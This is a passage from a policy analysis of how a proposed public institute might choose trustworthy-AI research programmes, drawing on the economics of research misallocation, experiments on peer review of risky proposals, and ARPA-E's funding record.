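Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, trace this argument to early work including articles by Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Nelson stressed that basic research often proves useful in fields where the company that paid for it does no business. Arrow stressed that knowledge isn't used up when people use it, so society loses whenever a price keeps someone from using it. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), who estimated that the return on innovations to society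 is about twice the return to the innovators.

Much research on trustworthy AI benefits many organisations besides the one that funds it. A method that predicts when a medical model will be wrong is useful to every hospital and every maker of such models. Its inventor could keep it secret to stay ahead of rivals, but then hospitals and regulators could not check that it works. Companies do have good reason to fund work that reduces visible mistakes, because customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them. The institute should look for methods that mainly benefit outsiders or the makers of rival models.

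### Races that draw companies to the same research

Even a company that collected the full benefit of its inventions could choose the wrong projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, model two firms working on the same problem, where the firm with the better result takes the whole reward. Society needs only one good solution, from either firm. If a firm tries a different method from its rival's, it is more likely that one of them succeeds where the other fails. Part of that benefit goes to the rival, so the firm undervalues it, and the two choose methods that are more similar than is best for society.

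Suppose the leading method has a 30% chance of working, and the firms share the reward equally if both succeed. If both use it, they succeed or fail together, so society has a 30% chance of a solution and each firm can expect 15% of the reward. If one of them switches to an unrelated method with a 15% chance, society's chance rises to 40.5%. But the switching firm's expected share falls to 12.75% while its rival's rises to 27.75%, so neither firm wants to be the one that switches.

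Dasgupta and Maskin also find that, in a large class of cases, competing firms take too much risk. In their example, a rival's product is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5. A firm can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both average 4.5, but since only the winner earns anything, the firm gains more from a very good result than it loses from a very bad one. The wider range raises the firm's expected reward by 0.28 but the expected quality of the better product by only 0.22, so the firm would pay more for the gamble than it is worth to society.

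This conflicts with the claim by Juijn and colleagues that most private companies are not in a position to take risks. The model leaves out bankruptcy and nervous investors, so it does not refute the claim. But it does suggest that different methods would justify a public institute more easily than bolder ones would.

Hopenhayn and Squintani extend the idea from one problem to many. In their model, a fixed number of researchers choose among problems of different value. Nobody owns an unsolved problem, so researchers crowd into the most rewarding ones until competition makes them no more attractive than the rest. In a small example, two researchers face one problem worth 3 and another worth 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 37.5% chance of solving it in a given period, and two together have a 50% chance. Over two periods, society does slightly better if they start on different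 problems (an expected 2.55 against 2.50). But each expects 1.25 from joining the other on the valuable problem and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser one, so both choose the valuable one.

The loss here is tiny, but it can grow when there are many problems. In one version of the model, where researchers cannot move after a discovery, society could gain up to about 20% if researchers were better distributed across problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be much larger when researchers move from problem to problem. An area can be "hot" in their sense because small improvements are easy to find there, even if it is unimportant.

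Companies may also neglect a technology because its market does not exist yet. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) describes a scientist who divides time between a product that sells now and one that may replace it later. An improvement to the later product earns nothing until the market changes, and by then somebody else may have improved on it and taken the sales. *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012) gives the example of electric cars, which had no mass market at the time, so a better one would have earned little profit.

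In a numerical example, the market has a 50% chance of changing, each improvement raises quality by 20%, and the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent. If others have a 50% chance of improving on the result, the scientist spends 3.8% of the time on the future product, while the best share for society is 11.2%. If their chance is 90%, the scientist's share falls to 0.2% and the best share rises to 12.1%, because later improvements benefit society but not the scientist. Mathematical proofs of an AI system's safety may be a future product of this kind. Few customers ask for them today, and a company that developed the methods now might lose the sales to a later competitor once regulators or insurers asked for them.

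In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) combine two of these distortions. Firms race towards easy projects of lower value, and they take on difficult projects when they can keep a larger share of the benefit. A government cannot correct this merely by making inventions more profitable. It would also have to take account of inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes reward only what somebody has invented. They may leave society worse off than no policy, according to an earlier abstract of the paper reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017). An institute that chooses its own programmes can consider inventions nobody is making, but it has to estimate their value without market evidence.

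### Evidence from the race for Covid-19 treatments

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) estimated how much racing distorts research, using data on pharmaceutical firms' Covid-19 projects from January to June 2020, mostly before governments offered large subsidies for vaccines. Experts expected vaccines to be harder to develop than drugs but more valuable.

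They illustrate the problem with a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6, where each loses half its value if the other already exists. Developing the vaccine first brings a total of 13, and developing the drug first brings 11. But a firm with many competitors is unlikely to be the one that develops the second product, so it prefers the project it can finish quickly. Higher rewards attract more firms and make this worse. The same could happen in AI, where a lot of money might speed up the field as a whole but still leave problems that take a long time to solve neglected.

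Bryan and colleagues estimate that a planner acting for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remained when they assumed firms earned the full social benefit of their inventions. Most of the gap therefore came from benefits the firms could not collect, as in Nelson's and Arrow's explanation, and the rest came from racing. These are estimates from one industry in an unusual half-year. If AI is similar, the institute should give more weight to whether anyone can sell a result than to how crowded the neighbouring research is.

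### Whether AI companies copy one another

Juijn and colleagues write that private companies are "mostly copying each other's strategies", which goes further than the racing models. Companies can choose the same strategy without copying, because each may calculate separately that it pays best. The difference matters for predicting what they will do next. A company that copies stays with the leader even when its own results favour another method, while one that races will leave a method once its prospects get worse. Acemoglu cites a model of copying from his work with Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, in which firms may delay their own research and imitate whatever succeeds.

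The companies' main products partly support the claim. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all offered general-purpose models, and Juijn and colleagues attribute the progress of such models mostly to growing computing power. Their list of neglected directions supports the claim less well, because companies were active in three of the four. Besides the work by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the list cites the start-up Conjecture for "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning. The report also gives no measure of how similar the companies' strategies are.

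Theory does not settle the matter either. In the model of *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, more intense competition leads firms to develop a greater variety of projects and duplicate less, but the variety a market produces can be too low, too high or just right. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* describes a cycle in which setbacks at the technological frontier drive firms into niches, until competition in the niches drives them back to the frontier. On that account, AI companies that look alike today might spread into niches after a setback.

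The claim is plausible for how companies build their largest models, but Juijn and colleagues have not established it for trustworthiness research. Similar strategies make a correlated failure more likely, which is a reason to want an independent institute. But they are weak evidence for funding any particular programme, because a start-up or a small team inside one of the large companies may already be working on it.

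### Why academics leave gaps of their own

Universities do not have to sell their results, so they might take up the research that companies leave. In MIT News' *The world is in the market for some clean-energy breakthroughs*, Acemoglu expects a broad range of ideas from universities because their incentives differ so much from the market's. Dasgupta and Maskin are less hopeful. They conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar", because scientists, like companies, race to be first, and whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit.

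Academics also have reasons to avoid risk. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, start from the fact that nobody can fully observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky a project was. A project may have failed because the scientist took a sensible risk or because they did very little. Rewards that encourage hard work therefore discourage risky projects.

Suppose that 90 of 100 scientists work hard and 10 do nothing. If they all have safe projects, which succeed 95% of the time when the scientist works, an average of 4.5 hard workers and all 10 idlers fail. A scientist who fails then has a 69% chance of being an idler. If they all have risky projects, which succeed 10% of the time when the scientist works, an average of 81 hard workers and all 10 idlers fail, and the chance is only 11%. A university that cannot tell safe projects from risky ones will hold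 failure against everyone, so a hard-working scientist who wants to keep a job will choose a safe project.

An ARPA-type agency can weaken this conflict. A programme director who chose the project and visits the team regularly knows how risky the project is and can see whether the team is working. The director can then renew the contract of a team that failed for good reasons.

Publication pressure also favours safer projects. A researcher on a two-year contract needs papers before the next application, and a six-year project that ends without a clear result may produce very few. James Evans, a researcher quoted by Inside Science, partly blames the tenure system and project-by-project funding. A scientist with a single funded project cannot balance a risky idea against safer ones as a venture capitalist does. Evans suggests funding investigators or whole groups instead.

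Not everyone accepts the premise that science needs more risk. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry notes that people widely assume risk-takers make more important discoveries, and says he has not examined the evidence closely enough to know if this is true. The institute needs only to find particular problems that academics avoid because failure would hurt their careers, and it can do that whether or not the general claim is true.

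Computing power is a more concrete obstacle. Juijn and colleagues counted some 32,000 specialised AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers in 2024, most of them from older generations, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. They believe academics have left for companies largely to test their ideas at a larger scale. A shortage of chips explains gaps only in research that needs many of them, and if a university team lacks only chips, the institute could lend it some instead of setting up its own programme. The case for a full programme is strongest when a problem takes many years, needs large machines and produces nothing to sell, because neither a university nor a company has much reason to start work on it.

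### A formula for additional impact

To compare programmes, the institute has to combine the size of the benefit with the chance that somebody else provides it. Let V be the value of the result, p the institute's chance of success and q the chance that others deliver the same result in time, meaning before people need it. The institute makes a difference when it succeeds and the others fail. If these two events are independent, the expected additional impact is

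V × p × (1 − q).

Suppose two programmes cost the same and would produce results of equal value, V. One is in a crowded area, where the institute has a 30% chance of success and others have a 60% chance. The other is in a neglected area, where the institute has a 10% chance and others have a 2% chance. The crowded area comes out ahead, with 0.12V against 0.098V. If the others' chance of success in the crowded area, q, rises to 80%, that area's figure falls to 0.06V and the neglected area is the better choice. The order reverses when q is about 67%, and hardly anyone can estimate q precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that.

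Independence is a generous assumption in a crowded area, where the institute would probably use methods related to everyone else's. Suppose the institute and the others all depend on one assumption that has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, the institute has a 40% chance of success and the others have an 80% chance. Their overall chances are still 30% and 60%, but the chance that the institute succeeds where the others fail is now 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 6%, half the original figure. The neglected area is now the better choice, even though q has not changed.

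The formula also leaves out the value of getting a result sooner. The biologist Peter Medawar, whom Dasgupta and Maskin quote, thought that if Watson and Crick had not discovered the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have done so very soon. That would put q close to 100% and the additional impact of their discovery near zero. But Watson and Crick did give other scientists the result earlier, which had some value.

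Let E be the value of having the result earlier when both the institute and the others succeed. The additional impact becomes p × [(1 − q) × V + q × E]. In the table, E is 20% of V, which would be right, for example, if the result came two years earlier and each year were worth a tenth of V.

| Area | p | q | Without credit for speed | With credit for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 30% | 60% | 0.120V | 0.156V |
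| Very crowded | 30% | 80% | 0.060V | 0.108V |
| Neglected | 10% | 2% | 0.098V | 0.098V |

With this addition, even the very crowded area beats the neglected one if E exceeds about 16% of V. But the institute earns the credit only if it finishes first, which is unlikely against companies with several times its computing power. In a crowded area, it should claim a benefit from speed only if it has a definite advantage, such as access to data that companies cannot get.

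### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Grant-makers in the effective altruism movement often compare problems by three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how few resources others devote to it, and tractability is how much progress additional work would bring. Importance corresponds roughly to V and tractability to p. Neglectedness resembles 1 − q, but it depends on how much others spend, while q is the probability that they will succeed. These can differ greatly, since a hundred teams may be stuck on one problem while three people are about to solve another.

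The two methods also give different weight to neglect. People who use the three criteria often assume that each doubling of resources produces the same progress. An extra €10 million doubles the resources of an area that has €10 million but adds only 1% to those of an area that has €1 billion, so under this assumption the neglected area can look about 70 times better. In the formula, lowering q from 60% to 2% multiplies the additional impact by only 2.45, so the neglected area is the better choice only if the institute's chance of success there is at least 41% of its chance in the crowded area.

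The right method depends on the research. Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption when a funder pays for many small projects and starts with the best ones. But a large, high-risk programme may need 20,000 chips before it can test anything, in which case the first €10 million achieves very little. For programmes of that size, the institute should estimate p and q directly and use the three criteria only to list candidates.

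### Areas that are neglected for a reason

Researchers may have looked at a neglected area and left because they saw no way forward, in which case neglect is evidence against a programme. Suppose an area is equally likely to be promising, with a 10% chance of success for the institute, or nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance. Then p is 5.5% and the additional impact falls from 0.098V to about 0.054V, less than in the very crowded area before any credit for speed. The institute would have to be at least 57% sure that the neglected area is promising to do better there than in the crowded one.

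Past examples of neglected ideas that later succeeded do not answer the objection. Acemoglu warns that even several cases in which more diverse research would have been beneficial do not prove that it looked worthwhile beforehand. Nobody keeps a similar list of neglected ideas that failed. David Levine, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, doubts that there is much of a problem. He told MIT News that transformative technologies are the product of many small steps, so companies working on small steps may develop them anyway.

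The institute can answer the objection only one area at a time, by finding out why researchers stay away. The explanations in this section lead to questions that a programme director can investigate:

- Could a company earn money from the result, and if so, why has none tried?
- Would the work take longer than a research contract or a doctorate?
- Does it need more computing power than a university has?
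- Did earlier teams give up, and has anything changed since then that would remove their difficulty?

If the answers show an obstacle that the institute can remove, the idea's neglect is weak evidence about its quality. But the director needs a strong argument that researchers were wrong to leave if they had the money, time and machines to continue.

It also helps to know who still works in a neglected area. In Acemoglu's model, researchers with unusual skills or beliefs work on unpopular technologies even when doing so is unprofitable, and so fill part of the gap. An area where a few capable people persist on little money is therefore more promising than one that even its enthusiasts have left. Those who stay may just be stubborn, so the director should also talk to people who gave up.

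### Displacing private money and moving researchers

So far we have treated q as fixed, but companies may respond to the institute. If a public body announces a large programme on interpretability, a company may decide to wait for the results and spend its money elsewhere. Suppose the institute's entry into the crowded area lowers the others' chance of success from 60% to 50%. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, only five percentage points more than without the institute, and the additional impact drops from 0.12V to 0.05V. If the others' chance fell below about 43%, the institute's programme would make a solution less likely. In the neglected area, even if everyone else withdrew, the additional impact would fall only from 0.098V to 0.08V.

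Companies could also change the kind of work they do. Bryan and colleagues note that when large non-profit organisations enter a race by working on the valuable long-term project, they may push firms further towards short-term ones. This does less harm if the institute is likely to finish the long-term project, but if the institute abandons it at a review point, nobody may be left working on it.

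Displacement is not inevitable. Bryan and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and Gaule on Covid-19 as evidence that research can sometimes increase substantially without crowding out other work, if public spending on the goal is large enough. A company that leaves the field may also invest in something else valuable. And if the institute publishes its methods, others may build on them, which would raise q instead of lowering it.

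Adding researchers is harder than adding money. The 2024 plan has 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year, and most experienced AI researchers who join will leave another job. If they were already working on similar problems at a university, the institute may add little beyond higher salaries and better machines. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model is useful here because it fixes the total number of researchers, so results can improve only by moving them between problems. In their example, taking one of two researchers off a shared problem lowers its chance of solution from 50% to 37.5%. Putting that researcher alone on an untouched problem raises its chance from zero to 37.5%. The move is worthwhile if the untouched problem is worth more than a third as much as the shared one.

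The calculation changes if the researcher was the only person working on the old problem. The chance of solving it then drops by the full 37.5 percentage points, and the move is worthwhile only if the new problem is more valuable, even ignoring the time needed to learn a new field. The institute should therefore recruit readily from crowded parts of the AI industry but be careful about recruiting from small trustworthiness groups. It could instead fund those groups where they are and train new researchers.

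## Experiments: how reviewers treat risky and novel proposals

The blueprint's rules depend on somebody being able to recognise a good big bet in a written proposal. Most public funders leave that judgement to peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how this works at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research. Two to five specialists study a proposal in detail, a committee of about twenty discusses it, and the members score it from 1 to 9. The NIH then funds proposals in order of average score, best first, until the money runs out. It departs from that order only about 5% of the time.

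Experiments with working scientists suggest that such a procedure would reject many high-risk, high-payoff proposals. They provide much less evidence about whether those proposals would have succeeded.

### A penalty for the most novel proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on hormone-related diseases and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty and gave each 15 proposals at random. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research, without knowing who had written it.

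To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published article. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all scores. But the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern, in which panels selecting research and development projects favour intermediate novelty and reject projects that are too novel.

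Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, but they could not randomise how novel each proposal was. They therefore adjusted for each proposal's topic and length and for its author's publication record, which they could do only for 689 of the 2,130 scores. They think experts misjudge very novel ideas by relying on knowledge of existing ones. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may instead be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down.

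Because assignment was random, there is firm evidence that closer expertise lowered scores. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, probably because they noticed more of its flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved a proposal by 32 places on average. But near and distant evaluators penalised novelty about equally, so a funder could not remove the penalty by choosing different reviewers.

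This matters for an institute that compares programmes from different fields. An established field such as formal verification can supply reviewers who know exactly where a proposal is weak, but a neglected area has few specialists, so outsiders would judge its proposals and might score them more generously. The institute should at least record how close each reviewer is to the subject before comparing scores.

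### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Committees usually discuss proposals before they settle on a score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested one part of this process, how evaluators respond to other reviewers' scores. The experiment took place in two medical grant competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on the human microbiome, where 369 evaluators reviewed 97 proposals. After entering a score, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to "other reviewers", and could then change their own.

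Evaluators who saw lower scores than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points more than those who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points, on scales that ran to 8 or 9. Written comments from the second competition show that evaluators who had seen lower scores were more likely to return to the proposal and look for weaknesses they had missed. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths.

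The imbalance is less certain than these averages suggest. Evaluators who began with a very high score never saw higher ones, and those who began with a very low score never saw lower ones. Evaluators who began with middle scores could be shown either. They changed their scores by −0.63 on average after seeing lower scores and +0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap widened to −0.91 and +0.51 when the researchers compared reviews by the same person, but this comparison used only 305 reviews and had much larger margins of error.

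Even so, sharing scores could change who won. In 160 reviews, the invented scores happened to match the other evaluators' real scores. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of these reviews and raised them in 14. If the awards had depended on these reviews alone, four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost their place. But each proposal had only about two such reviews, so the rankings were already unstable. The researchers also did not measure how risky the proposals were, so they infer the harm to bold projects from how evaluators treated criticism.

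Sharing scores also brought evaluators' ratings closer together. An institute that wants to know where its reviewers disagree should therefore collect their scores before they talk, and keep those original scores.

### Choosing among finalists

A large drug company ran an internal competition for "transformative breakthrough innovation" and told reviewers to look for bold ideas. Its managers felt that the company's scientists were too quick to reject high-risk projects. The competition offered each winning team about $2 million and 18 months to work on its idea. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) studied the final round, in which twelve teams presented their projects online in three sessions of four.

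Employees in the audience scored each project from 1 to 5 on five attributes. The company's formula gave triple weight to transformational potential, double weight to feasibility and to the team, and single weight to breadth of application and to the time needed for a first prototype. At the end of a session, participants divided an imaginary $100 among its four projects, with their own weighted scores on the screen. The researchers collected 503 evaluations, but only 61 participants completed the $100 exercise.

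When participants scored a project unevenly across criteria, they gave it less money than its overall score predicted. If they had rated a project 5 for transformational potential and 1 for time to prototype, they gave it $9.50 less, which is 38% of the average share of $25. The cuts were largest for projects that promised a large effect but looked hard to carry out, which roughly describes high-risk, high-payoff projects. The company's selection panel may have been more tolerant of such projects. One of its four winners had ranked ninth in the audience's overall scores but third for transformational potential.

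Krieger and Nanda read this as a handicap for transformational ideas, but the participants may have been reasoning sensibly. The company's formula adds the scores, whereas expected value is the chance of success multiplied by the benefit. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of producing a benefit of 100, and another has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 10. A reviewer might rate the first 5 for potential and 1 for feasibility, and the second 3 and 4. With the company's weights for potential and feasibility, both projects get 17 points. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 and 12, so a reviewer who tries to follow expected value would choose the second project. But the first is better, because its true expected value is 10 and the second's is 6.

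The five-point scale causes the mistake because it cannot show that one benefit is ten times as large as another. A trustworthiness institute could avoid the mistake by asking reviewers to estimate the probability of success and, roughly, the size of the benefit, then multiplying the two itself. The estimates would be crude, but reviewers would no longer have to give neighbouring ratings to very unequal benefits.

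### How the scoring rule changes the winner

After reviewers score the proposals, the funder has to combine the scores. Suppose five reviewers rate three proposals from 1 to 9, with 9 the best. The variance in the table measures how much the reviewers disagree about a proposal. It is the average squared distance of the proposal's scores from their mean.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest score | Variance | Average + 0.1 × variance |
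|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 | **7.2** | 8 | 0.2 | **7.2** |
| B | 9, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 6.2 | **9** | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 3, 3 | 6.0 | 8 | **6.0** | 6.6 |

Proposal A has the highest average score, B has the highest single score and C has the most disagreement. The last column adds a small bonus for disagreement to the average. A still ranks first under this rule, but C overtakes B, so a funder with money for two proposals would choose A and C instead of A and B.

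Carson and colleagues estimated the size of the bonus by asking 313 scientists with NIH grants to act as funders. Each scientist ranked four projects in each of four rounds. They saw titles and abstracts from real grants, along with thirty invented review scores for each project and the average and spread of those scores. The scientists cared most about the average. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the chance that they chose a project by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. But they also preferred projects that divided the reviewers, and would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance was one point higher. This preference was stronger when the project was close to their own research.

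The scientists' preference was modest and would change few decisions. When Carson and colleagues applied it to four sets of review scores, 4–6% of the funded projects would have been different, or about 10% with the preferences of the scientists who knew the field best. The scientists faced no consequences for their choices, and only about 9% of those invited completed the study. Seeing the spread printed beside the average may also have suggested to them that it should count.

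Money also affected scientists' tolerance for disagreement among reviewers. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. The one they dropped tended to have more divided scores than the three they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for divided scores. An institute that has to cut its portfolio should therefore check that it isn't dropping programmes just because reviewers disagree about them.

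Rewarding disagreement helps high-risk proposals only if they divide reviewers more than other proposals do, and the medical school experiment gives reason to doubt this. Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals received lower scores than the rest but that their scores were no more spread out, so a bonus for disagreement would have done little to help them. Reviewers can also disagree because some misread the proposal or because they come from different fields, and neither reason makes the proposal more worth funding.

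Any rule also gives reviewers a way to manipulate the result. If funding depends on the highest score, one friend on the panel can get a proposal funded. If it depends on disagreement alone, a hostile reviewer who lowers a score for C from 3 to 1 raises its variance from 6 to 9 and improves its ranking. The combined rule is less vulnerable to this, because the same change lowers C's total slightly, from 6.6 to 6.5.

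### Lotteries and champions

Some funders draw lots when reviewers cannot separate proposals. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and may accept a few outstanding ones, and the funder chooses among the rest at random. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* cites the Swiss National Science Foundation, which has used lots to break ties. Ties are common when few people review each proposal. Carson and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of NIH review in which five proposals near the top had the same average score, and they suggest using the variance in scores to separate such proposals.

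A lottery can help a bold proposal only if the proposal reaches the draw. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals pass a minimum score, three of the 30 are bold, and there is money for ten. Drawing ten at random would fund one bold proposal on average, while choosing the ten with the highest scores might fund none. But if reviewers score all the bold proposals below the minimum, the draw cannot fund any of them. In the table, a draw among all proposals that average at least 6 would give A, B and C the same chance, and raising the minimum to 6.5 would leave only A in the draw.

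A lottery would be hard to defend for the institute's main programmes. It could select five that all rest on the same assumption, and a portfolio should avoid that risk of correlated failure. A lottery is better suited to small first-stage projects, which the institute might start in large numbers and later reduce to a few.

Another option is a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the others dislike. Carson and colleagues report that some foundations have tried this, and it could protect proposals from a single negative review. They cite Jerrim and de Vries (2020), who found that one such review reduced a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were good.

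Carson and colleagues tested whether low scores weigh more than high ones, though they did not test the ticket itself. For the scientists in their study, replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. This seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Lane's evaluators were reconsidering their own judgement after learning what others thought, while Carson's scientists were weighing other people's finished scores. A funder might therefore let reviewers supply independent scores and give the final decision to someone else. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, works somewhat like this, since its programme directors can override the scores.

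A champion rule can lead a funder to back a reviewer's mistakes as well as their insights. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of becoming wrongly excited about a mediocre proposal, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three reviewers and 40% with ten. Reviewers should get very few tickets, perhaps one per round, so that using one on a whim leaves fewer, or none, for better proposals. The institute should also record who used each ticket and why, so that it can later see whose enthusiasm was justified.

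### Other fields and later results

Three of the four main experiments took place in academic medicine and the fourth in a drug company. A field experiment published since, *Beyond feasibility filters* (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2026), comes from engineering. In it, 354 evaluators judged 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. The paper argues that a mix of expertise among evaluators helps an organisation recognise innovation.

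Reviewers of AI proposals may behave differently from reviewers in other fields. A team can often test an AI idea on a small model within weeks, so reviewers could see an early result and would have to guess less. But many AI researchers have been trained in the same successful methods, which could make them more suspicious of other approaches.

The largest awards in these experiments were also only about $2 million, less than a thousandth of what one of ten equal programmes would cost under the 2024 plan. Reviewers may be more cautious when awarding billions, and they would have much more time to examine each proposal.

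None of the four studies followed the projects to see which succeeded, so they cannot show that the rejected ideas were good. Short follow-ups might also mislead, because highly novel papers have less impact than others at first and more later, according to Nesvisky's (2016) summary of work by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan. A funder that checked citations after three years could wrongly conclude that its cautious reviewers had been right. Researchers have compared the later work of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and by the NIH, but the two schemes differ in far more than how they score proposals.

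A proper test would randomly assign proposals to different selection rules and follow the results for many years. Carson and colleagues consider this politically unrealistic for a large public agency, though they noted in 2023 that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment on decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. A trustworthiness institute could try it with small projects, by funding some that a champion supported but whose average scores were too low for funding. But it would need more than 400 projects under each rule to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence, so it would have to pool its results with other funders.

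## Agency records: what ARPA-type and other risk-taking funders achieved

Agency records can show what became of funded projects, whereas experiments on reviewers show only how a selection method treats proposals. The most useful record comes from ARPA-E, the US energy research agency. Its programme directors have been free to overrule reviewers since it began making awards in 2009, and it kept both the review scores and the projects' results. Researchers have also studied two funders that instead give long grants to individual scientists.

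### How an ARPA-type agency chooses

The US government created the first ARPA for defence research in 1958 and later set up similar agencies for other fields, including energy and health. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) identifies organisational flexibility and the authority given to programme directors as the two main elements of the model. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how ARPA-E, the energy agency, hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Because directors cannot make a career at the agency, they gain little from a record of safe choices.

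At DARPA, a proposed programme has to answer eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are, in paraphrase:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
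5. What could go wrong?
6. How large a budget does the work need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The fourth question is about the size of the payoff, and to answer the eighth, the director has to plan review points. But a director could answer all eight well for a programme that a company was about to start anyway. An institute that cares about additional impact should add a ninth question about who else might do the work and how soon. It should also ask for a probability of success, because directors can list risks without estimating how likely failure is.

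At ARPA-E, a new director first designs a programme around a technical target. In 2010, for example, one programme aimed for electric-car batteries that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. Researchers send in short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, and applicants can reply to their comments. The director recommends which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The battery programme had $35 million and funded ten teams.

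According to *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, researchers had submitted 10,227 concept papers to ARPA-E by the end of 2015. The agency encouraged full proposals for 19% of them and then selected 24% of the full proposals, so about one idea in twenty received an award.

Azoulay and his co-authors think the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, where existing companies and funders do a poor job of developing good ideas. They picture a technology's progress as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. An ARPA-type agency works on technologies near the start of that curve. Trustworthy AI seems to fit this description, since no approach has worked yet. It fits less well in that researchers have no agreed unit of trustworthiness, whereas a battery programme can aim for a price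 per kilowatt-hour. A director would have to devise a convincing measure before holding a team to a target.

### Directors who overrule their reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney compared ARPA-E's choices with a strict ranking by review score. If a director had selected nine projects, for example, they checked whether these were the nine proposals with the highest average scores. Of the 165 projects that had ended by 2015, 55% would not have been selected under the strict ranking. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%, the share of full proposals that the agency rejected. The directors' choices were therefore much closer to ignoring the scores than to following them.

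Directors paid more attention to enthusiastic reviewers than to critical ones. In an analysis that included each proposal's highest and lowest scores (out of five), an extra point on the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest made no detectable difference. This resembles the golden ticket for a reviewer who champions a proposal, except that ARPA-E's directors could also ignore the champion. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also tended to choose those that divided reviewers, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

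The reviewers' comments may have mattered too. If one of three reviewers called a proposal "creative", its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than expected from its average score. But of the fifteen words the researchers tested, only this one clearly predicted selection after they allowed for the score. Even if none of the words mattered, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 14%, so the finding needs confirmation.

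Apart from any preference for bold proposals, directors had reason to depart from the scores because they wanted each programme to include different technical approaches, so that at least one might reach the target. The battery programme, for example, backed new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. An outside reviewer who reads six proposals cannot know which would make the whole programme more varied. This is a strong argument for giving the final choice to someone who sees all the proposals and can pick approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

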